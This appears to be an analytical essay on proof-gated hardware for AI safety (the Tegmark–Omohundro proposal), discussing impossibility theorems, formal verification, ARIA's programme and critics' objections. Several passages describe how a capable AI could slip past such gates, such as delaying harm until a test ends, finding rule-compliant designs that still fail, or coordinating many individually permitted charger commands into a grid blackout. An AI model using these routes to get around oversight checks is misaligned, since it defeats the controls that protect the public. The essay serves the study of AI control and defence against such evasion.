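Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. They would then move on to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains those factories depend on. Controlling the chips would also let governments limit how fast AI advances. Omohundro has since named other examples, including DNA synthesisers, military hardware of all kinds and drones that could spread something dangerous.

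He expects the first contracts to be digital versions of rules that people already follow, such as the US government's detailed rules for biohazard laboratories. AI could help with the translation. According to his essay, a formal description is usually four to ten times as long as the informal one, so a 100-page manual would become roughly 400 to 1,000 pages. People would have to check those pages carefully, because the gate would enforce any errors in them.

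Omohundro believes that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that more refined ones can come later. For example, a rule that a drone must not crash into things is coarse, while a rule that it must respect people's privacy is much more subtle.

His view is most convincing for machines with few legitimate uses. A rule that a missile cannot launch without certain signatures does not refer to harm, and making it too strict causes few problems in peacetime because nobody needs to launch one. Rules for general-purpose chips are harder to write because the same calculations might help to design a vaccine or a weapon. A coarse rule would either block a lot of useful work or let through some of the harm. The simplest rules for such chips limit how much computing someone can do, or where, and these limits could slow a dangerous project without anyone having to identify it.

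### How AI began to supply the proofs

In 2023 there were not enough proofs available for the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that an OpenAI system had proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020, and that one from Meta had reached 82.6 per cent in 2022. But people had already proved those theorems. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) reported that many researchers expected that within about two years AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD.

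That forecast was too cautious. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a formal proof in Lean. Mathematicians now use Lean for pure mathematics, but it began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. A gate would also need proofs that code is correct.

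The next month OpenAI published two more results, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). OpenAI's AI found both arguments, and a formal version of each was finished a day later. One result proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The other disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logical puzzles, which hundreds of papers had relied on. Its failure is another reason to prefer gates that check complete proofs to gates that rely on cryptography.

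The largest of these proofs is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Anthropic's AI model Claude for about six weeks. The formal version has about 17 million lines.

The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), two independent checkers accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds and 3 minutes 15 seconds. Finding the proof therefore took more than eighteen thousand times as long as the faster check. A drone's computer might not be able to check a proof of this size, but the proofs it needed would usually be far shorter.

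The verifiers did much of what a gate would have to do with a proof from an untrusted source. Because a Lean file can run malicious code on the computer that reads it, they first exported the proof in an inert form. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the proof-checking programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also confirmed that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

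They did all this without understanding the argument. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of it, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human did, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some mathematicians find this unsatisfying, but it would be normal for a gate, because Tegmark and Omohundro only asked people to understand the specification and the checker.

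The Riemann hypothesis was easier to specify than a safe laboratory, which has no equally settled definition. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on exactly what the hypothesis stated, and Lean's library already contained a formal version.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean does not correspond to its accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the mathematics is probably sound. A similar mismatch between a gate's formal specification and its explanation could be more serious, because the hardware would enforce the formal version, while an official who had read only the explanation would have approved a different rule.

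### Programmes that are building parts of it

The best-known similar public programme is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing a power grid, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind checks of this kind.

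In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

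It then dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that risky AI might not become openly available, which events had proved false. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the direction also changed because timely international agreement on such checks has become less likely.

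These changes are mixed evidence about proof gates. They support Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would soon be good at finding proofs. The spread of open models also strengthens the case for guarding devices, because a gate on a device works even if everyone has the AI. But governments and manufacturers would have to agree on common standards for a network of gates, and ARIA now thinks a similar agreement is unlikely to come in time.

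The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send messages over the internet instead of dedicated wires. The firewall would be a fairly modest gate, with a rule about which messages can pass. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme was still accepting applications for cybersecurity work on a rolling basis in September 2026 and is due to end in late 2027.

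An earlier programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, is a good precedent for this work. It put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Kathleen Fisher led the programme. In 2025, while still at DARPA, she announced money to help defence companies adopt such methods, which she called "tried-and-true technology" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). She later became ARIA's chief executive.

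Verified software is still rare, however. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more code in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify it has not kept up. She hopes AI will also do most of the proving. If it does, the result will depend on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, which people will still have to examine closely.

These programmes are building useful parts, but not the network of gated devices that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. The physical parts may prove the hardest. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested, as a small demonstration, designing a mechanical lock that could be proved impossible to pick. One sceptical reader called this a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that it would not succeed by the end of 2026. The reader would win if nobody had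 tried to build the lock, or if the attempt had failed in design, in manufacture or when a lock-picker tested it.

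## Whether the impossibility theorems apply to a gate that may refuse

Computability theory rules out a procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is harmful. A proof gate does not need such a procedure, even though it receives programs and commands from strangers. It only has to check whether a valid proof came with the request. If none did, the gate refuses the request, which does not mean that the request was harmful.

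Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem concerns only the perfect judge, and even people who doubt that anyone can contain a powerful AI accept this limit. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody can contain one, but grants that the proof works "but only for arbitrary programs".

The HaltHarm program used in the impossibility argument shows how refusing avoids the contradiction. HaltHarm runs some program T and then harms people if T stops. Suppose somebody submits it to a gate whose rule forbids harm. If T stops, HaltHarm is harmful, so there is no valid proof that it is harmless, and the gate correctly refuses it. If T runs forever, HaltHarm is harmless, and the gate lets it through if the sender can prove that T runs forever. Otherwise, the gate blocks a program that would have hurt nobody. No harmful program runs in any of these cases, and the gate never has to solve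 the halting problem.

Because the gate refuses by default, the only mistake a gate with a sound checker can make is to block something that meets the rule. A gate that refused everything would never let harm through, but it would be useless. The theorems therefore leave open whether a gate can be both safe and useful, which depends on how many safe requests it has to refuse.

### What every checkable rule leaves out

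Pérez-Acle studied this drawback directly in November 2026. He imagines an AI that submits programs to a machine, which admits or rejects each one on finite, checkable evidence. He calls a finite rule backed by such evidence a rulebook. In a proof gate, the specification, axioms and checker are the rulebook, and the proofs are the evidence. A rulebook is sound if it never certifies a program for the wrong category.

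His first theorem concerns prohibitions, such as "never open the safe". Evidence can confirm every violation, since the number of the step at which the program opened the safe is enough. But no sound rulebook can certify every program that never opens it. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem, by much the same argument as the one about HaltHarm.

Some other rules are even harder to check. A secrecy rule might require a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received. If one report is shorter so far, the program may have finished, which would be a leak, or it may just be slow. No rulebook can certify all the programs that comply with this rule or all those that violate it. The same is true of a rule that a program must eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle advises basing a rule, where possible, on something the program visibly does, such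 as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can settle that permanently.

He also shows that the safe programs a rulebook leaves out can be quite short. For any sound rulebook with a checker *n* bits long, one can write a program, *q*, that contains a copy of the checker, searches for a certificate that *q* is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If there were such a certificate, *q* would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified a harmful program. Since a sound rulebook never does that, the search goes on forever and *q* never opens the safe. So *q* is safe, but the rulebook cannot certify it. *q* is longer than the checker by a roughly fixed amount. Pérez-Acle built *q* for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was 938 to 949 characters each time. Adding *q* to the rulebook would not help much, because the new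 rulebook would have an uncertifiable safe program of its own, and the number of omissions is always infinite.

The theorem guarantees that a gate will refuse some safe programs, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will want those programs. Nobody loses anything when a gate refuses *q*, because *q* does nothing except search. Somebody could attach the same search to a useful program, but the program's author could also remove the search.

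A time limit makes every case decidable. If a program must finish within *T* steps, a gate can run it in isolation for *T* steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this. For any checker, there is a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so a checker that answers well before the time limit is wrong about that program. He tried eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the whole run was always right and took *T* + 1 steps. One that simulated half the run was wrong every time about the program written against it, which opened the safe three steps after the halfway point.

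An always-correct checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. Both limits apply only to checkers that must classify every program correctly. Otherwise, the memory limit would be a serious problem for proof gates, whose checkers are meant to be small enough for people to trust. A small, fast checker can still be sound if it refuses whatever it cannot certify, and Pérez-Acle accordingly says that analysing code "buys speed only by abstaining".

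### What a gate can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle's last main theorem is more encouraging. Let *P* be the set of permitted programs, and let *O* be the ones that the gate is obliged to let through, perhaps because the device would be useless without them. The gate does its job if the set *A* that it admits satisfies

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

Such a gate admits everything in *O* and nothing forbidden, and it may admit any, all or none of the other permitted programs. A gate that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when there is a set *A* between *O* and *P* whose membership some procedure can always decide. If the gate may keep a request waiting indefinitely, it only needs a procedure that eventually confirms every member of *A* and never confirms anything else.

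For example, *O* might consist of programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. A gate can recognise these programs by their form and admit them all, even though no rulebook can certify every safe program. At the other extreme, if the gate must admit every safe program written in a general-purpose language, then *O* equals *P* and no gate can succeed. Letting the gate make random choices does not help if it must never admit a forbidden program.

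The theorem is not deep, and Pérez-Acle says part of it restates earlier work. It is useful because it directs attention to *O*. Critics of gates need to show that people will want programs or commands that no practical gate can certify, and defenders need to show that the ones people want can be proved safe.

Engineers already use gates of this kind. The Linux kernel can run small programs written in a format called eBPF, but a checker examines them first. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the others, including some that are safe. Proof-carrying code works the same way, except that the sender supplies the proof. The gate checks that proof and stops, so it does not have to search for one.

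### What happened with random programs

Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then tested a policy of running each program for a fixed number of steps and permitting it if nothing bad had happened. With 8 steps, this policy missed none of the unsafe 4-instruction programs but 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. With 32 steps, it missed 0.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and with 128 or more it missed no unsafe programs of any length.

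He concludes that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Five years earlier, the Cambridge researchers who replied to Alfonseca and colleagues had similarly written that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. A superintelligence that wanted to do harm would probably make that effort, for instance by delaying the harm until the test had finished. But a gate that requires a proof of safety would refuse such a program.

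Those figures describe a policy of letting through whatever has behaved well so far, which is the opposite of default refusal. Two of Pérez-Acle's other experiments come closer to measuring the downside of a gate. He ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language and applied methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence. These methods could certify 98.2 per cent of the programs for safety and were never wrong. For the secrecy rule, they could certify only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status he could determine.

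In the other experiment, he examined every simple machine with three, four or five states and applied a very crude rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Many of the machines it wrongly refused contained the operation in a place they would never reach. An exact analysis of such small machines is possible and would have admitted every safe one, so the wrong refusals were due to the crude rule rather than to undecidability. None of these percentages can be used to predict how a real gate would perform, because the programs people send to a DNA synthesiser are not random.

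### A valve and a chip

Suppose a valve adds a chemical to a water tank. A command is a list of at most 100 settings, each a whole number of litres from 0 to 10, and the valve releases each amount over one minute. The rule allows at most 200 litres a day. There are more than 10<sup>104</sup> possible lists, but the gate never has to consider them all. It receives one list, checks that every entry is between 0 and 10, adds the entries to the day's running total and compares the result with 200. (Without the running total, an AI could send a permitted list every 100 minutes and flood the tank.)

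This gate accepts every list that meets its rule. The halting problem is irrelevant to it, and the AI hardly needs to supply a proof, because the gate can do the addition itself. Whether 200 litres is harmless is a separate question that depends on the tank and the people who drink from it.

Suppose the operators want the valve to respond to the water pressure, which a sensor reports as one of ten levels. A command becomes a table with 100 rows and ten columns, giving a setting for each minute at each pressure. The gate can still check it with arithmetic, by adding up the largest setting in each row. But it will now refuse some safe tables, because those largest settings may never all occur on the same day if, for example, the pressure can't jump from its lowest level to its highest within a minute. The AI could prove such a table safe by using a known limit on how fast the pressure changes.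 Each extra freedom in the commands gives the prover more to prove and creates more cases where the gate might refuse something safe.

A chip that runs arbitrary code offers the most freedom. It might receive a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran such a program for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without taking the forbidden action. A similar program, which tested the false claim that every square is below one million, took the forbidden action at step 1,001.

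AI has made some progress on Goldbach's conjecture. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports a September proof of a weaker statement, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The full conjecture was still open in early December, so a chip that demanded a proof would refuse the program, although most mathematicians would bet that it is safe.

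The refusal need not be permanent. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that many published mathematical results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Before November 2026, a program whose safety depended on one of those results might have had no proof. Its owner could now attach one and resubmit the program without any change to the gate.

The chip's owner can also choose not to judge the program at all. If the Goldbach program runs on an ungated chip and can do harm only by sending commands to the valve, the valve's own gate will limit it to 200 litres a day whether the conjecture is true or false. The gate can check each command as it arrives, so it does not have to predict what the program will eventually do. This is a strong reason to put gates between the AI and the device, as in Omohundro's later version of the proposal, rather than on the chip itself. But such gates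 protect people only from harms that pass through a gated device. The valve's gate cannot stop a program from designing a weapon and displaying the design on a screen, because doing so involves no command to the valve.

### Designing for proof and losing generality

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. In reply, Omohundro dealt with the halting problem much as the Cambridge researchers had, and stressed that engineers can design systems that can be proved safe.

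This is a good answer to the theorem, as the valve example shows. The valve's designers made checking easy by writing its commands as a list of numbers. They gave up little, since a valve only has to open and close. A drone that follows a fixed list of points gives up more, because it cannot change course to avoid a bird. Its designers could add a small verified program that handles obstacles within the permitted area, and the gate would have to check that program only once.

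A general-purpose chip is much harder to restrict without losing what people bought it for. Users would lose little if every program had to finish within a fixed number of steps, because nobody can wait forever for an answer. But this would not help much, since Pérez-Acle's result on time limits means that some of those programs would still take almost the full time to judge correctly. If the chip ran only programs that came with proofs, checking them would take little computation, but users would lose every program that nobody could prove safe.

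At present that would include most of the AI people use. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. It adds that treating the rounded numbers inside a computer as exact makes the mathematics easier but the conclusions irrelevant. The difficulty comes from size rather than undecidability, since a single pass through a neural network always finishes. Tegmark and Omohundro expected to replace such networks with ordinary verified code before deploying them. If the replacement were less capable or took years to produce, that loss or delay would be one of the drawbacks of a gate on chips.

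### Must a system without a proof have a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro make a bolder argument for accepting this drawback. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

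The completeness theorem alone does not establish this. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof from the usual axioms, the theorem supplies a structure that satisfies the axioms and contains a counterexample. But that counterexample would be larger than every ordinary number, so the Goldbach program, which counts 4, 6, 8 and so on, would never reach it, even on an ideal computer with unlimited memory. The program would be safe, but there would be no proof of its safety from those axioms. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in this way, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some statements of arithmetic are.

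The argument therefore depends mostly on the number of states. Tegmark and Omohundro are right about a machine that has finitely many states and whose rules we fully know. We could in principle follow such a machine from its starting state through every possible input and list every state it can reach. Either the list includes a forbidden state, which gives a way to violate the rule, or it proves that the machine is safe.

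But the proof may be far too long to write down. Suppose the Goldbach program stops when it reaches the largest number that fits into 64 bits, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Computers have already confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, more than a fifth of the way, so a proof by checking every case is conceivable. If the program uses 128 bits, a billion computers each testing a billion even numbers a second would need about five trillion years to check every case. A short proof may exist, and a general proof of the conjecture would cover both programs. Until somebody finds one, the gate has to refuse the 128-bit program, and the refusal is not evidence of a flaw in the program.

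Nor is a flaw that exists always one that an adversary can find. If a lock opens for a single 128-bit number, nobody can prove that a stranger will never open it, because he might guess the number. His chance is about one in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> per guess. Taken literally, the argument would condemn the digital signatures that Tegmark and Omohundro want their own contracts to check. Their list of research problems includes a sensible remedy, which is to prove that a bad outcome has a probability below some stated limit. (For signatures, such a proof still has to assume that no one knows a method much faster than guessing.)

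The violation may also exist only in the engineers' description of the device. The drone whose plan reached 117 metres had no safety proof because its engineers allowed for an error of 5 metres. If the real drone never strays more than 2 metres, the flight was safe and the proof was missing only because the engineers were cautious. If engineers assume too small an error, somebody can prove that a dangerous flight is safe.

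Tegmark and Omohundro's other argument is more convincing. They concede that infrastructure might be safe even if no one has written down a proof, but point out that people would then have to rely on weaker evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture or manipulate. That is a reason to demand proofs even if many systems without them are harmless. They think the safety would be worth a fair amount of inconvenience and possibly great expense. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, and put the world economy at $105 trillion a year.

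### How to measure the cost

People who accept all the theorems can still disagree about whether that trade-off is good, because they differ on how many useful requests they expect a gate to refuse. Pérez-Acle suggests that researchers now choose one application, define precisely which programs a gate must admit for it, and find out whether a checkable set contains all of those programs and no forbidden ones.

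An experiment could start with a month's commands from a working laboratory, a delivery company or a data centre. Experts would mark the commands that the device should carry out. An AI would then have a fixed time to prove that each command met the gate's rule, and the researchers would count how many of the acceptable ones the gate refused. The AI should also be allowed to rewrite a refused command and try again, as with the drone that can lower its route by 2 metres. The experiment should mainly measure the share of useful commands that still fail after rewriting, and how long the others wait. A separate team should try to get harmful commands through, because a gate with a lax rule would also refuse few commands.

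The tolerable refusal rate would differ between devices. If a synthesiser refused 1 per cent of orders, a biosafety board could probably review the refusals by hand. If a data centre received 10,000 acceptable jobs a day and its gate refused 1 per cent of them, 100 users a day would ask for an exception. At a refusal rate of 50 per cent, most users would probably look for chips without a gate.

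## Whether a proof can rule out harm in the physical world

Even a gate that never refused a useful command could allow a disaster. It checks each command against a written rule and a description of the device, but harm depends on what happens in the physical world. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that he and Omohundro meant proof in the strong sense of harm being "impossible according to the laws of physics". A mathematical proof alone cannot establish that, because it shows only that the rule will hold if the description is accurate. Somebody still has to measure whether the description is accurate and decide whether obeying the rule would prevent the harm.

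The courier's drone could fail in either way. Its engineers assumed that it never strays more than 5 metres from its planned line. If a gust can push it 8 metres, a drone with a valid proof can reach 123 metres, which is above the 120-metre limit. Even if the engineers' figure is right, the drone could stay below the limit and drop its parcel on a pedestrian. The proof would not rule this out, because nobody had written a rule about parcels.

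The specification problem is the difficulty of writing a rule that captures what people mean. A height limit is easy to specify, but many ordinary ideas are very hard. A commenter on Tegmark and Omohundro's paper gave the example of recognising a dog, which is a much simpler idea than harm. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, and a formal rule would have to state which combinations of them show a dog. Nobody knows how to write that rule. The closest option is to train a neural network on pictures of dogs and use whatever it computes as the definition, which means trusting the network.

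*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Ammann, Omohundro and others, separates a world model, which describes how an AI's outputs would affect its surroundings, from a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier checks the outputs against both. In the drone example, the 5 metres belong to the world model and the 120 metres to the specification.

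Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers listed specific threats and explained why each is or isn't a problem. He is right that the problem has moved, but the new one may be easier. People can test the figure of 5 metres by flying the drone in bad weather, and there is no comparable test of whether an AI is safe.

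### Mars landers and simulated cells

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the most detailed case against such proofs. It begins by pointing out that proofs are about symbols. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the tool PropCheck to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. This did not prove that the landing would succeed, since a short circuit could still have ruined it. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

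Dickson concluded that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods. He also wrote that no engineered system had a proof of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. A commenter offered ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, as a counterexample. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and others published a formal verification of ACAS X in 2015, and the system has since gone into use. Their proof covered the movement of aircraft as well as code. But it addressed only part of the problem, and it assumed that the aircraft follow the advice and that nothing on them breaks. The guarantee is useful, but it applies to an approximation of the world, which is consistent with Dickson's conclusion.

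Dickson's next limitation is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one "minimal" cell, with two billion atoms, which is far simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as easy to simulate as the minimal cell, simulating one body for one year would take almost a billion billion times as much computing.

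A perfect theory of the body would also need data on a particular body's initial state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had to correct its errors by hand. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes.

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but thought it would come too late to help with models and specifications. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on those, so he saw no reason to think that adding AI experts of human ability would transform them. He thought only a superintelligence might, and the protection would be needed before one existed. AI has since become good enough at finding proofs to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can yet give it an exact statement of what makes a virus harmless, so his doubts about modelling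 are still reasonable.

### The dispute over DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and had only recently discovered that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut. The proof would also need quantum chemistry.

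Another critic, who is keen on proof-carrying code, described a similar difficulty that involves no biology. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. It is much harder to prove that the program will never set off an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The program might send that server only ordinary requests, in an order that happens to crash it. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the server's code and the code of every other system the program might reach. The critic thought it feasible to prove that a program will withstand attacks, but not that it is no threat to anything else, unless it is put back in a box where it can affect nothing at all.

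In the same discussion, David Manheim found Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, but objected that serious proposals involve checking much narrower rules. To guarantee that a synthesiser never makes certain listed pathogens, the gate only has to compare each order with the list, not simulate a human body. The same is true of the biosafety board's list in Omohundro's later version.

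The critics read the 2023 paper correctly, since it does call for designs that are provably safe for humans. But the narrower proposal is the better one to judge, and their objection does not apply to it because it requires a proof that the machine follows the list, not a proof about biology.

### How exact a model has to be

Omohundro also disputed the claim that science lacks complete rules for the physical world. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics accounts for everything in ordinary experience, up to energies of about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10. An AI would therefore find it extremely hard to exploit an undiscovered law using ordinary equipment. This eases the concern about unknown physics but does little to solve the modelling problem. Scientists already know the laws that govern a cell, but they could simulate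 only about 20 minutes of a very simple cell.

His better argument is that a proof often does not need a simulation. Take a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. If *x* is its distance from the resting point and *v* its speed, its total energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

stays constant. Since ½*mv*² is never negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point, however long anyone waits. Nobody has to know where it started or how fast it was moving. For this system the guarantee is permanent and needs very little data, contrary to what Dickson expected in general. But it does assume that nobody pushes the weight, and no one has found a similar shortcut for the effects of a virus on a body.

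Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point about models in general. A statement that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Ammann wants models that allow for everything the real system might do, and perhaps for some things it never would. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

Such a model may allow for too many possibilities. Omohundro gave the example of computing *x* − *x* when *x* lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a crude method that treats the two *x*'s as unrelated numbers can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1, which is true but nearly useless. A gate that used this method with a limit of 0.5 would refuse the calculation. Better methods keep track of how the quantities are related, but this gets harder as systems grow. Hatfield-Dodds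 does not believe anyone can produce useful bounds of this kind for the systems that matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such models among its research directions and describes them as "challenging to construct". Tegmark and Omohundro themselves listed bounding the errors in a formal model of hardware as an open problem.

Ammann offers a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as an encouraging case. Its engineers trained it in a simulation, where the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to imitate. Modelling the rubber as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. She admits that there is no proven limit on the error in this approximation. She proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup if they diverge. *Foundation World Models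 for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes making this checking continuous. For example, if traffic patterns changed and a delivery agent's safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject risky updates and have the agent gather more data.

Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitors but thinks they would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. A monitor is useful only when there is time to recover, though. It could prompt a drone that drifts off course to land, but it would not help a laboratory that had already released a virus.

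Omohundro also appealed to ordinary engineering. The world has about five million bridges, many have stood for centuries, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers keep collapses rare with design rules and safety margins, and an AI could supply a proof that its bridge follows the rules. Another participant replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that follows every rule but still collapses.

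Suppose a structure has 100 parts in a row, each up to 1 millimetre too long or too short. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 6 millimetres. An adversary who chose every error could make it 100, far more than a 30-millimetre margin that would easily cover the random errors. Omohundro accepted that present engineering practice would not withstand a powerful AI. He added that an engineer's figures for steel beams are no protection if somebody has tampered with the steel. His answer is to model the adversary too, so the proof must cover the worst case within the limits the engineers assume.

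### What a narrow rule still permits

A rule against listed pathogens must define what counts as a match. A genome of 30,000 letters has 90,000 versions that differ from it in one letter, and about four billion that differ in two. All of these would get past a rule that blocks only exact copies. Blocking similar sequences as well would catch them, but would also stop some harmless research. Neither rule would block a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Allowing only sequences on an approved list would block it, but would delay new medicines. Hatfield-Dodds challenged advocates to write a specification for a biology laboratory that would prevent unsafe outcomes without also preventing the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

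Manheim's other examples leave similar gaps. A computer that requires the right credentials does not restrain a person who has them. A chip that works only in one country will run anything there. These rules are still worth having because they remove the easiest routes to harm. Most terrorists would struggle to find another route, but a superintelligence would be much better at finding one.

Some advocates would accept a proven limit on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that even a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be far too high. The limit also has to allow for the number of orders. If the limit is one in a million for each order, ten million orders could produce ten disasters on average.

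People may also take "provably safe" to mean more than the proof establishes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise this worry about a related technique, certified robustness, which guarantees that small changes to an input will not alter an AI model's answer. They warn that users' expectations of the word "guaranteed" may themselves create security risks.

### A hundred thousand chargers

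Actions that are each acceptable can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a region has 100,000 chargers for electric vehicles, each with a gate that limits it to 10 kilowatts. The specification is clear, the proof is trivial, and every gate works perfectly. An AI that controls the charging schedules tells all of them to start at full power at exactly six o'clock. Demand rises by

100,000 × 10 kW = 1,000,000 kW = 1 GW,

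which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A minute later the AI switches them all off, and then on again. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so this could cause a blackout, particularly on a small grid. If the same chargers had started at random times over an hour, demand would have risen by only about 0.3 megawatts a second, and the operators would hardly have noticed.

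No charger has broken its rule. Each charger's gate receives a command to draw 10 kilowatts at six o'clock, and that command is the same whether the other 99,999 chargers are idle or about to start. If the gate has no other information, it must give the same answer in both cases, so it must either permit the blackout or stop an ordinary driver from charging a car.

Sometimes a better local rule is enough. If the grid can cope with a change of 10 megawatts a second, and there are 100,000 chargers, each charger's share is 100 watts a second. A charger that raised and lowered its power at that rate would take 100 seconds to reach 10 kilowatts, and few drivers would mind. But whoever wrote the rule would have to know how many chargers there are. If the number doubled, the rule would no longer protect the grid. It would also fail if the AI controlled heating systems and household batteries at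 the same time.

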